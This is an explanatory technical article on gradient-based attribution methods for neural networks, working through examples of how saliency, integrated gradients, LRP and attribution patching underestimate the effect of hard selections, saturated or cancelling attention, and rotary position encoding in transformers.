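# When gradient attributions miss selection, routing and position in neural networks

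## What gradient attributions measure and how networks select information

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. Given one input and one output, such a method scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, or each internal part of the network. It computes the scores from derivatives, which measure how the output would respond to tiny changes in those parts. Common machine-learning frameworks compute derivatives automatically because training requires them, so the scores take little computation even for very large models. Developers use the scores to debug classifiers, and researchers use them to find the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour.

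Gradient attributions work to the extent that a network's response to a tiny change resembles its response to a change big enough to matter, as it does for much of what networks compute. But networks also make selections, such as taking the largest of several numbers, copying a word from elsewhere in a text, or using the fact that a word comes third. A selection often stays the same under a tiny change but switches under a larger one.

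### Tiny changes and finite changes

Let $F(x)$ be the output of interest, for example the score that an image classifier gives to the class "dog", and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the numbers that make up the input. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when $x_i$ moves by an infinitesimal amount and everything else stays put. The gradient is the list of all $n$ partial derivatives. Multiplying it by an actual step $\delta$ gives a first-order estimate of what that step does:

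$$F(x+\delta)-F(x)\approx\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The estimate is exact for a step of any size if $F$ is linear, but if $F is nonlinear$, it is good close to $x$ and may be poor further away. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives the example of $\min(x, 5)$ at $x = 8$. Moving $x$ from 8 to 8.01 leaves the output at 5, so the derivative is zero, and the function is said to be saturated there. Moving $x$ from 8 to 0 lowers the output by 5.

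Two ways of measuring importance can disagree even for a linear function. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) consider a forecast of capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. By the derivatives, $x_2$ matters more, because an extra dollar in $x_2$ adds \$10 to the final capital and an extra dollar in $x_1$ adds only \$1.05. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and $x_2$ for \$10,000, so the ranking reverses. Both rankings are correct, but the first describes small changes around the present input, while the second compares the present input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent information (here, no investment). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,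 Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method makes such assumptions, which anyone who publishes scores should state.

### Four ways of turning derivatives into scores

Saliency is the derivative of the output with respect to an input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for image classifiers with a single backward pass, which works from output to input and produces all the derivatives at once. They kept the size of each derivative and dropped its sign. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative moves the class score a lot, and such pixels tend to lie on the object. The resulting maps were good enough to locate objects, although the network had learned from class labels alone. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning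 entry, which used location labels.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, giving $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models, where practitioners have long multiplied a coefficient by the feature's value to explain a prediction. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, its embedding. Each token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding, which is a single signed number.

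Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the single derivative with an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, average the gradient along it and multiply by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For $\min(x,5)$ with baseline 0 and input 8, the derivative is 1 over the first five eighths of the line and 0 over the rest. Its average is 5/8, and multiplying that by 8 gives 5, the whole change in output. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They use a black image as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text. In one application, they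 found which words in a question led a classifier to predict that the answer would be a number or a date.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog reports that an image classifier gave a photograph the label "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961, yet the gradient × input scores of all the pixels added up to only 0.000046. As the photograph was brightened in steps from black, the probability jumped while the image was still dark and stayed flat after about a fifth of full brightness. Gradient × input uses only the derivatives at full brightness, where the probability was barely changing. IG averages the derivatives over all the steps, so it includes those from the range where the probability jumped.

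Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score itself and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, under fixed rules. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay constant from layer to layer. In their basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ that feeds it

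$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. Suppose three neurons contribute 4, 3 and −1 to neuron $k$, and $R_k$ is 12. They then receive 8, 6 and −2. The usual product is a heatmap of evidence for and against a class.

LRP belongs with the gradient methods, although its rule contains no derivative and, as Bach and colleagues point out, applies even to neurons whose response jumps. Ancona and colleagues proved that a standard variant of LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, which replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. For rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, that ratio equals the derivative, so in networks built from them the variant gives the same scores as gradient × input.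 *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already shown this for piecewise-linear networks.

### How attention moves information

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that almost all current language models use. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text and updates it at each layer. Most of the arithmetic treats every position separately. Attention is the step that moves information between positions, and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel.

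A head working at one position first multiplies that position's vector by a learned matrix to get a query. Two more learned matrices produce a key and a value for every position the head can read from, which in a language model means the current position and all earlier ones. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, is the attention score $s_j$ of position $j$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

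$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and sums the products, and the layer adds this sum to the vector at the current position.

The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head blends three values. It turns scores of 10, 5 and 0 into 0.993, 0.007 and less than 0.0001, so the head in effect copies one value. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (8 in their model) because they suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients extremely small. They were concerned about training, but attribution methods use the same gradients.

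The values contain the information an attention head moves, and the queries and keys determine which positions it comes from, which is called routing. Suppose a long message contains "the door code is 7421" and ends with a request to repeat the code. The values at the digits carry "7", "4", "2" and "1". The match between the query at the end of the text and the keys at the digits makes a head read from those digits rather than from a phone number two lines above. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats these two parts as separate circuits with separate weight matrices, a query-key circuit and an output-value circuit.

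Some attribution methods deliberately leave out routing. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe how the usual extension of LRP to transformers treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This is known as frozen attention. It simplifies the decomposition because a head's output is a linear function of its values when the weights are constant. But all the relevance that enters the head then flows to the values, and none reaches the queries and keys. A later variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then propagates the weights' share back through the softmax by gradient × input.

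### Selecting by index and by position

Softmax weights can shift gradually, whereas the result of hard selection changes only in jumps. The standard example is argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. For the list (3, 7, 5) it returns 2. Raising the 5 to 6.9 leaves the result at 2, but raising it to 7.1 changes the result to 3. Top-$k$ selection works the same way but returns the positions of the $k$ largest numbers.

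Unlike argmax, the maximum has a nonzero derivative with respect to its largest input, so a small change to the 7 changes the output by the same amount. Simonyan and colleagues work this out for max-pooling, a layer common in image networks that keeps the largest number in each neighbourhood. The largest entry gets the whole gradient, and every other entry gets zero, however close it is to the largest.

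Reading a list at an index is the other basic form of hard selection. Given a list $v$ and an index $i$, the operation returns $v_i$. The derivative of the output is 1 with respect to $v_i$ and 0 with respect to every other entry. It has no derivative with respect to the index, because the index must be an integer. A transformer can imitate the operation with an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one position. The values then hold the list, and the queries and keys determine which entry is read.

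A network needs information about each token's position to find "the third word" or "the word before this one". Attention alone doesn't provide it, because shuffling the keys and values together leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Position encodings supply this information. Vaswani and colleagues gave each position a vector of sines and cosines with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10{,}000\cdot 2\pi$, and added it to the token's embedding at the input. Learned position vectors did almost equally well in their tests. Other designs put position information inside attention. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) explains that the T5 language model adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance between the two tokens.

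Rotary position encoding, by now a core component of modern transformers, as Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) put it in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, adds nothing. It splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the position. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes, the turn comes after the query and key matrices have done their work, whereas an encoding added to the input has to pass through them. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) derives the effect on the score. With $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$, a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ give

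$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big)=q^{\top}R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

The rotated query depends on the absolute position $m$, but position affects the score only through the difference $n-m$. A query and key at positions 7 and 4 produce the same score as they would at positions 107 and 104. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed, so the head has both fine and coarse measures of distance.

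Rotary encoding leaves the values unrotated and stores no position vector, as the equations in *Translution* (2025) show. Position therefore enters a rotary transformer only through routing, by changing which tokens a head reads from. An added encoding instead puts position in the token's vector from the start, so the values can carry it too. A rotary model has no position input for an attribution method to score.

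### Activation patching and attribution patching

The direct way to learn what an internal part does is to change it and see what happens. Activation patching is the standard procedure. An experimenter picks two prompts, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and a metric such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the Italian prompt and stores the output of one part, for example one attention head at one position. Next comes a run on the French prompt in which the stored output replaces the part's own, while everything downstream recomputes as usual. The change in the metric is the part's effect. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, with $n$ for the part, $\mathcal{M}$ for the model and $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric, it is

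$$I(n)=\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}\mid n\leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}}))\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

This makes a finite change and measures the effect of that one replacement exactly, but each part needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Running the model 2.7 billion times for one pair of prompts is impractical.

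Attribution patching replaces the runs with the first-order estimate from the start of this section. It takes the difference between the part's two activations and multiplies it by the gradient of the metric on the clean prompt:

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x^{\text{noise}})-n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes supply the activations for every part, and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of parts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to the connections between parts. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all the parts by the estimate, then actually patching those at the top. This identifies false positives, which score high but have little effect when patched. It misses false negatives, parts that matter when changed but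 score near zero, because they rank too low to be patched.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) warn in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the estimate can be far from the measured effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the gap to the quadratic term that a first-order formula leaves out, assuming that the metric is smooth near the starting point. A selection can make that assumption less reliable. Sharkey and colleagues listed the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem in 2025, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) offers a partial answer. It also gives a rule of thumb that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has moved by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is nearly 7 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient at the starting point is tiny whether or not a realistic change of input would move the score that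 far. Some parts with tiny gradients do nothing under any change an experimenter would care about, while others redirect the whole computation. When does a small gradient mean that a part is unimportant?

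## Why selection can leave a gradient of zero

For a pure lookup, a gradient of zero is no evidence that a part is unimportant. Take a list of values $v$, an equally long list of scores $s$, and a rule that returns the value with the highest score:

$$y=v_{\arg\max(s)}$$

With $v=(20,50,90)$ and $s=(3,7,5)$, the second score is the largest, so $y$ is the second value, 50. The derivative of $y$ is 1 with respect to that value and 0 with respect to the other two. The derivatives with respect to the scores are also 0, because a tiny change to any score leaves the second one the largest. Yet raising the third score from 5 to 8 changes $y$ from 50 to 90. Gradient × input assigns 50 to the second value and 0 to everything else, which correctly shows which value reached the output but not why it was selected over the 90.

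*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* derives the general result by writing the lookup as $y=\sum_i \pi_i v_i$, where $\pi$ has a 1 in the position of the highest score and 0 elsewhere. For a fixed $\pi$, $y$ is linear in the values. The derivative of $\pi$ with respect to the scores is zero except where two scores tie for highest, where $\pi$ jumps and has no derivative. An if-statement is the case with two branches. If a program returns $g_1$ when $p\ge 0$ and $g_0$ otherwise, the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero everywhere except at $p=0$, however far apart $g_1$ and $g_0$ are. The same kind of hard selection occurs in language models that send each token to the top few of many expert subnetworks.

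The omission is harder to notice when one variable both determines the choice and supplies the content. Suppose a bank charges 10% on transfers below \$1,000 and 30% on transfers of \$1,000 or more. At \$900 the fee is \$90 and its derivative is 0.1, so the first-order estimate for raising the transfer to \$1,100 is an extra \$20. The fee actually rises by \$240, to \$330. The derivative looks normal because it isn't zero, but it measures only the amount's effect at the current rate and omits its effect on which rate applies.

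### The gradient of a soft selection

Attention uses softmax where a lookup uses argmax, so its selection does have a derivative everywhere. Let $z$ be the output to explain, $s_j$ the attention scores and $\alpha_j$ the attention weights. Write $g_j=\partial z/\partial\alpha_j$ for the rate at which $z$ rises with the weight on position $j$. In the simplest case $z$ is the head's own output, $\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$, and $g_j$ is just the value $v_j$. Raising one score raises that position's weight and lowers all the others, since the weights have to sum to 1:

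$$\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial s_j}=\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j),\qquad \frac{\partial\alpha_k}{\partial s_j}=-\alpha_j\alpha_k\quad(k\neq j)$$

The chain rule adds up the effects of all these shifts on $z$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}=g_j\,\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)-\sum_{k\neq j}g_k\,\alpha_j\alpha_k$$

Because $1-\alpha_j$ is the sum of the other weights, the two terms combine into the form that Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*:

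$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}=\alpha_j\sum_k\alpha_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) writes the same quantity as $\alpha_j(g_j-\bar g)$, where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of the $g_k$. To first order, a score matters if its position already has some weight and its contribution differs from the average of what the head reads.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 1, 0 and 0, the derivatives of the head's output with respect to the scores are about 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060. They sum to zero because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the attention weights. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, the derivative for the top score falls to 0.0067, about a thirty-third of its earlier value, even though the head attends to that position more strongly.

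*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) shows that the gradient reaching a value is the gradient at the head's output multiplied by the attention weight, summed over all the positions that attend to it. A value with a weight of 0.993 therefore receives almost the whole gradient, while its score receives almost none. The gradient with respect to the query is a sum of the keys, each multiplied by its score's derivative and divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If all the score derivatives are tiny, the query's gradient is tiny too, and earlier parts of the network that affect the output by shaping that query receive little gradient through it.

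### Saturation

The score gradient nearly vanishes when one weight is close to 1. Every term in the formula contains a product of two different weights, and at most one of the two can be large. *Echo* (2026) proves that if attention is exactly one-hot, meaning a weight of 1 on one position and 0 on the rest, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query is exactly zero. Finite scores never quite get there, but they approach it exponentially fast. If the top score leads all the others by at least $\Delta$ among $T$ positions, a bound in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) gives

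$$1-\alpha_1\le (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}$$

For two positions and a lead of 10, the right-hand side is 0.000045. For 1,000 positions it is 0.045, so a longer text needs a larger lead to reach the same saturation. *SSA* (2025) gives a lead of about 4 as the point where the top weight is close to 1. That is right for two positions, where the weight is 0.982. But if 999 competitors all trail by 4, the top weight is only about 0.05.

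Two papers give reasons to expect trained heads to saturate. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer in which training adjusts scores and values together and every position has to produce the same target vector. Under the paper's assumptions, every position's attention converges to a single token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained one-layer, one-head models on a task that requires different behaviour at a trigger position. Across 1,000 test examples, the head put nearly all its weight on the first token from every non-trigger position. With ReLU attention instead of softmax, the model reached comparable accuracy without this concentration. Both are toy settings, and they don't establish how many heads in a large model saturate on an ordinary prompt.

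### Cancellation

The gradient can also vanish while attention is spread out. Edin and colleagues give the example of weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 with values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. For the first score the formula gives

$$0.5\times\big[0.5\,(1-1)+0\,(1-0)\big]=0$$

Raising the first score takes weight from the second position, which holds the same value, so the gain and the loss cancel. The derivative with respect to the first *weight* is 1, because it is calculated with the other weight held fixed. The gradient becomes zero when it is propagated back through the softmax.

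True softmax weights are never exactly 0, so the cancellation is only approximate. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values as before, the derivative for the first score is 0.005. Edin and colleagues prove a general bound for the case where $g$ is the same at all significant positions, meaning those whose weight exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$. The derivative for each significant score is then at most $\epsilon\,\alpha_j$ times the summed differences between $g_j$ and the $g_k$ of the negligible positions. The values themselves needn't be identical, so two positions can carry different information and their effects still cancel if the output currently responds to both at the same rate.

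Saturation and cancellation require different experiments. When one weight dominates, a large enough change to a single score switches the head to another position and changes the output. In the example with two equal values, deleting either score alone shifts its weight to the other position, and the output stays at 1. Only deleting both brings the output down to 0. Patching one score at a time would therefore give the same misleading result as the gradient, that neither score matters. A finite intervention avoids this problem only if it changes the redundant positions together. Edin and colleagues call this compensation between positions attention self-repair and report finding it in every language model they tested.

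Sometimes the zero is correct. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a paper on very deep diffusion transformers, proves that if all the values a head can read are identical, the gradient with respect to every score is exactly zero. No change to the scores could then alter the head's output, since every weighted average of identical values is the same. In the example with values 1, 1 and 0, switching to the third position would change the output. The score gradient can be near zero in both cases, so the analyst has to look at the values to tell them apart.

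### A score gap of 10

An example with two positions shows the size of the error. Suppose the values are 1 and 0, and the first score exceeds the second by a gap $\Delta$. The output is then the first weight, $z=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and its derivative with respect to the gap is $z(1-z)$. At a gap of 10, the output is 0.99995 and the derivative is 0.000045. Lowering the first score by 20 changes the gap to −10. The linear estimate of the change in output is −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009. The true change is −0.9999, about 1,100 times as large.

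The same calculation for other starting gaps, each time moving from $\Delta$ to $-\Delta$, gives:

| Starting gap | Output | Derivative | Linear estimate of change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.39 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.42 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.14 | −0.96 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 |

At a gap of 1, the estimate is fairly close to the true change. At 2, it is a little over half the true change, and at larger gaps the estimate shrinks while the true change keeps growing. As the gap goes from 10 to −10, about nine tenths of the drop happens between 3 and −3, and the derivative at 10 barely reflects it.

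A linear estimate does worse on a switch between two positions than on the earlier example of $\min(x,5)$, because the switch is flat at both ends and all of the change happens in the middle.

If both endpoints are available, an exact formula can replace the linear estimate. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the structure of the softmax derivative but puts a logarithmic mean where the derivative has a weight. For a weight that goes from $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha'_j$ as its score changes by $\Delta s_j$, the rule is

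$$\ell_j=\frac{\alpha'_j-\alpha_j}{\log\alpha'_j-\log\alpha_j},\qquad \alpha'_j-\alpha_j=\ell_j\Big(\Delta s_j-\frac{\sum_k\ell_k\,\Delta s_k}{\sum_k\ell_k}\Big)$$

In the example, both logarithmic means are very close to 0.1. The first score changes by −20 and the second by 0, so the average in the fraction is −10, and the weight changes by 0.1 × (−20 + 10) = −1. When the two endpoints coincide, $\ell_j$ equals $\alpha_j$ and the rule reduces to the ordinary derivative. The rule requires someone to choose a second input, and it would not reveal the switch if both inputs were on the same side of it.

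### How far a small weight is from mattering

A position the head currently ignores has a small weight $\alpha$, and its score derivative is small for that reason alone. The distance to the point where the head would read from it follows from the definition of softmax. Adding $B$ to one score multiplies its exponential by $e^B$ and leaves the others as they were, so the new weight is

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha e^B}{1-\alpha+\alpha e^B}$$

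The weight reaches one half when $e^B=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which for small $\alpha$ gives the earlier rule of thumb, $B\approx\log(1/\alpha)$. If the weight starts at 0.001, increasing the score by 3 raises the weight to only 0.02. An increase of 5 raises it to 0.13, 7 to 0.52 and 10 to 0.96. For an increase of 7, the linear estimate of the change in weight is 0.007.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same property in practice. Adding a bias $B$ to an instruction's attention scores gives it an advantage of roughly $e^B$ over each competing instruction that also applies.

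Each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ makes the gradient about ten times smaller but adds only 2.3 to the score increase a position needs to reach a weight of one half. A position with a weight of one in a million needs an increase of 13.8, twice as much as one with a weight of one in a thousand, but its gradient is a thousand times smaller. Ranking positions by gradient therefore greatly exaggerates how far the ignored ones are from being selected.

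### Surrogate gradients are derivatives of something else

Zero gradients are also a problem for training, because gradient descent can't improve a hard choice that has no gradient. Developers get around this by substituting another derivative in the backward pass. Attribution might be able to use the same substitute.

The simplest substitute for the zero gradient is the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. A neuron outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the backward pass treats that threshold as the identity function. The paper calls the result "clearly a biased estimator". Its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but may be wrong with more layers. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) calls the corresponding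 rule for argmax "not an assertion, but a construction", meaning that the programmer replaces the derivative of one function with another function.

For the lookup with values (20, 50, 90) and scores (3, 7, 5), the score gradient depends heavily on how the backward pass is constructed. The true gradient is (0, 0, 0). Straight-through gives (20, 50, 90), which assigns 50 per unit to the winning score even though raising that score further has no effect. A variant that keeps argmax in the forward pass but uses the softmax derivative in the backward pass gives about (−0.5, −3.7, 4.2). Its only positive entry is the third, which suggests that promoting the third item would raise the output. But these numbers describe a blended lookup that the program never ran, and they would change with the softmax temperature.

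Jang, Gu and Poole introduced Gumbel-softmax in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) to handle random choices. Adding Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each option and taking the argmax draws an exact random sample. Gumbel-softmax replaces that argmax with a softmax of the same inputs divided by a temperature. At low temperatures the samples are nearly one-hot but the gradients are very noisy, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. In a test on generating images of handwritten digits through categorical codes, their method reached a loss of 101.5, against 110.9 for plain straight-through. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which independently introduced the same distribution, states that the gradients are biased for the original discrete objective but unbiased for a continuous surrogate.

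Some theory supports surrogates, mostly for averages over random choices. If a network picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected output changes smoothly with the probabilities even though each single pick jumps. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) recounts a derivation in which straight-through estimates the gradient of that expectation, using a linear approximation for the difference in output between two options. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) finds that, for one neuron that either fires or doesn't, the surrogate exactly equals the derivative of the firing probability of a noisy version of the neuron, provided that the surrogate's slope fits the noise. Both results concern averages, not the explanation of one deterministic choice on one input.

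In larger networks, a surrogate gradient can even have the wrong sign. Gygax and Zenke built a network of steep sigmoid units in which one hidden unit feeds two others, and the output adds the first of these and subtracts the second. The sigmoids are smooth, so the surrogate gradient can be compared with the true derivative. With their parameters, and leaving out a common positive factor, the added unit contributes about 0.0035 to the true derivative and the subtracted unit about −0.0007, so the total is positive. A surrogate a quarter as steep changes these to 0.0114 and −0.0173, which makes the total negative. The subtracted unit was close to saturation in the real network, and flattening the curve exaggerated its influence. They also integrated the surrogate gradient around a closed loop in parameter space. This integral must be zero for the gradient of any function, but it wasn't zero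 here, so the surrogate isn't the gradient of some smoother loss either.

*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), which presents two libraries that automate hard forward and soft backward passes, warns that the gradient can still be zero when a program multiplies two hard functions. If the programmer wraps each function separately, the product rule multiplies each surrogate derivative by the other function's hard output. The gradient is therefore zero where both hard outputs are zero. Wrapping the whole product instead gives a nonzero gradient.

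Some attribution methods soften the softmax on the backward pass. Edin and colleagues recompute it at a higher temperature, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) lists as 2. In the example with a gap of 10, this raises the derivative from 0.000045 to 0.0033. The linear estimate for the full switch becomes −0.07, still far from −1. Softening makes the route detectable again, which helps in finding candidates to test, but the resulting number doesn't measure the effect of the switch.

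### Where the gradient remains informative

A soft selection has a large gradient when its scores are nearly tied. With two positions, values of 1 and 0 and equal scores, the derivative of the output with respect to the first score is 0.25, its maximum. Raising that score by 1 adds 0.23 to the output, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.25. A head that splits its attention almost evenly between two positions with different contents will therefore show up in a gradient attribution, and the scores involved will get sensible credit.

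Lowering the temperature makes the selection harder and narrows the region in which this works. At a temperature of 0.1, the derivative rises to 2.5 at the tie but is only 0.00045 at a gap of 1. The derivative at the tie overstates the effect of raising the score by 1, because it predicts a change of 2.5 when the output can rise by only 0.5. As the temperature goes to zero, the selection becomes the lookup again, and the derivative vanishes on both sides of the tie and grows without limit at the tie itself.

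A network's final choice is often less of an obstacle to gradient attribution than the choices inside it. An image classifier outputs "dog" by taking an argmax over its class scores, or logits. The resulting index has no useful gradient, but the logits do. If "dog" has a logit of 7.0 and "wolf" 6.5, the difference of 0.5 changes smoothly with the pixels, and its gradient shows which small changes would narrow it. If the difference falls by 2 for each unit increase in some feature, the label should flip after an increase of roughly 0.25, as long as the slope stays constant over that range. The earlier comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" used a difference of scores as its metric for the same reason.

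The same can be done inside an attention head. The gap between two attention scores is the dot product of the query with the difference between the two keys, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. For fixed keys, its derivative with respect to the query is $(k_1-k_2)/\sqrt{d_k}$, which depends only on the keys and so is the same whether the gap is 1 or 10. An analyst can therefore get a usable gradient for what pushed a head towards one position by differentiating the score gap instead of the model's output. Measuring how much the output depends on that position still requires a finite change, such as moving the attention elsewhere and running the rest of the model.

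## What the attribution axioms promise for functions that jump

Integrated gradients (IG) compares two inputs that can be far apart, so it seems to offer a way around the zero gradients of a selection. Sundararajan and colleagues also defended it with axioms that every attribution method ought to satisfy. IG satisfies these axioms for a large class of functions, but that class excludes hard selections. It includes very sharp soft selections, though a program that samples the gradient at a few dozen points can still return a badly wrong score for them.

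### Three axioms

Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature receives a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that give equal outputs on every input, however differently they compute them. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in output:

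$$\sum_i A_i(x,x')=F(x)-F(x')$$

Plain gradients violate sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes from 0 to 1. The derivative at 2 is zero, so saliency and gradient × input both give $x$ a score of 0. Along the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so IG multiplies the average derivative, 1/2, by the change in input, 2, and gives $x$ a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

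LRP breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that always agree:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). IG gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both networks. The basic LRP rule matches these scores for the first network but gives 2 and −1 for the second. Intermediate steps drop out of IG's result because derivatives obey the chain rule, but LRP replaces derivatives with ratios that do not obey it. Surrogate gradients also depend on how the network is implemented, since they change with where the programmer puts the substitute derivative.

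IG satisfies all three axioms for suitable functions. It is implementation-invariant because it uses only derivatives of the overall function. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line from $x'$ to $x$. Sensitivity follows from completeness because, when only one feature changes, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ makes every other feature's attribution zero, so the changed feature's attribution equals the whole difference in output.

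Some later papers get this wrong. The impossibility theorems discussed below are about methods that satisfy their axioms, including IG, but Sarpong and Commey describe them as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata together. IG's completeness doesn't require a function to be non-decreasing, but Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, write that it does, and cite Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Lundstrom and colleagues were correcting a different claim, that only methods which integrate gradients along a path can satisfy a certain set of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues had borrowed that result from the economics of cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so the proof doesn't carry over without an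 additional axiom.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a strong form of the symmetry axiom contradicts the combination of sensitivity, completeness and linearity once step functions of a single feature are allowed.

### An exact step

Suppose the output is 0 for $x < 0.5$ and 1 for $x \ge 0.5$, with baseline 0 and input 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it doesn't exist, and a single point adds nothing to an integral. IG is therefore 0 even though the output changes by 1, so both completeness and sensitivity fail.

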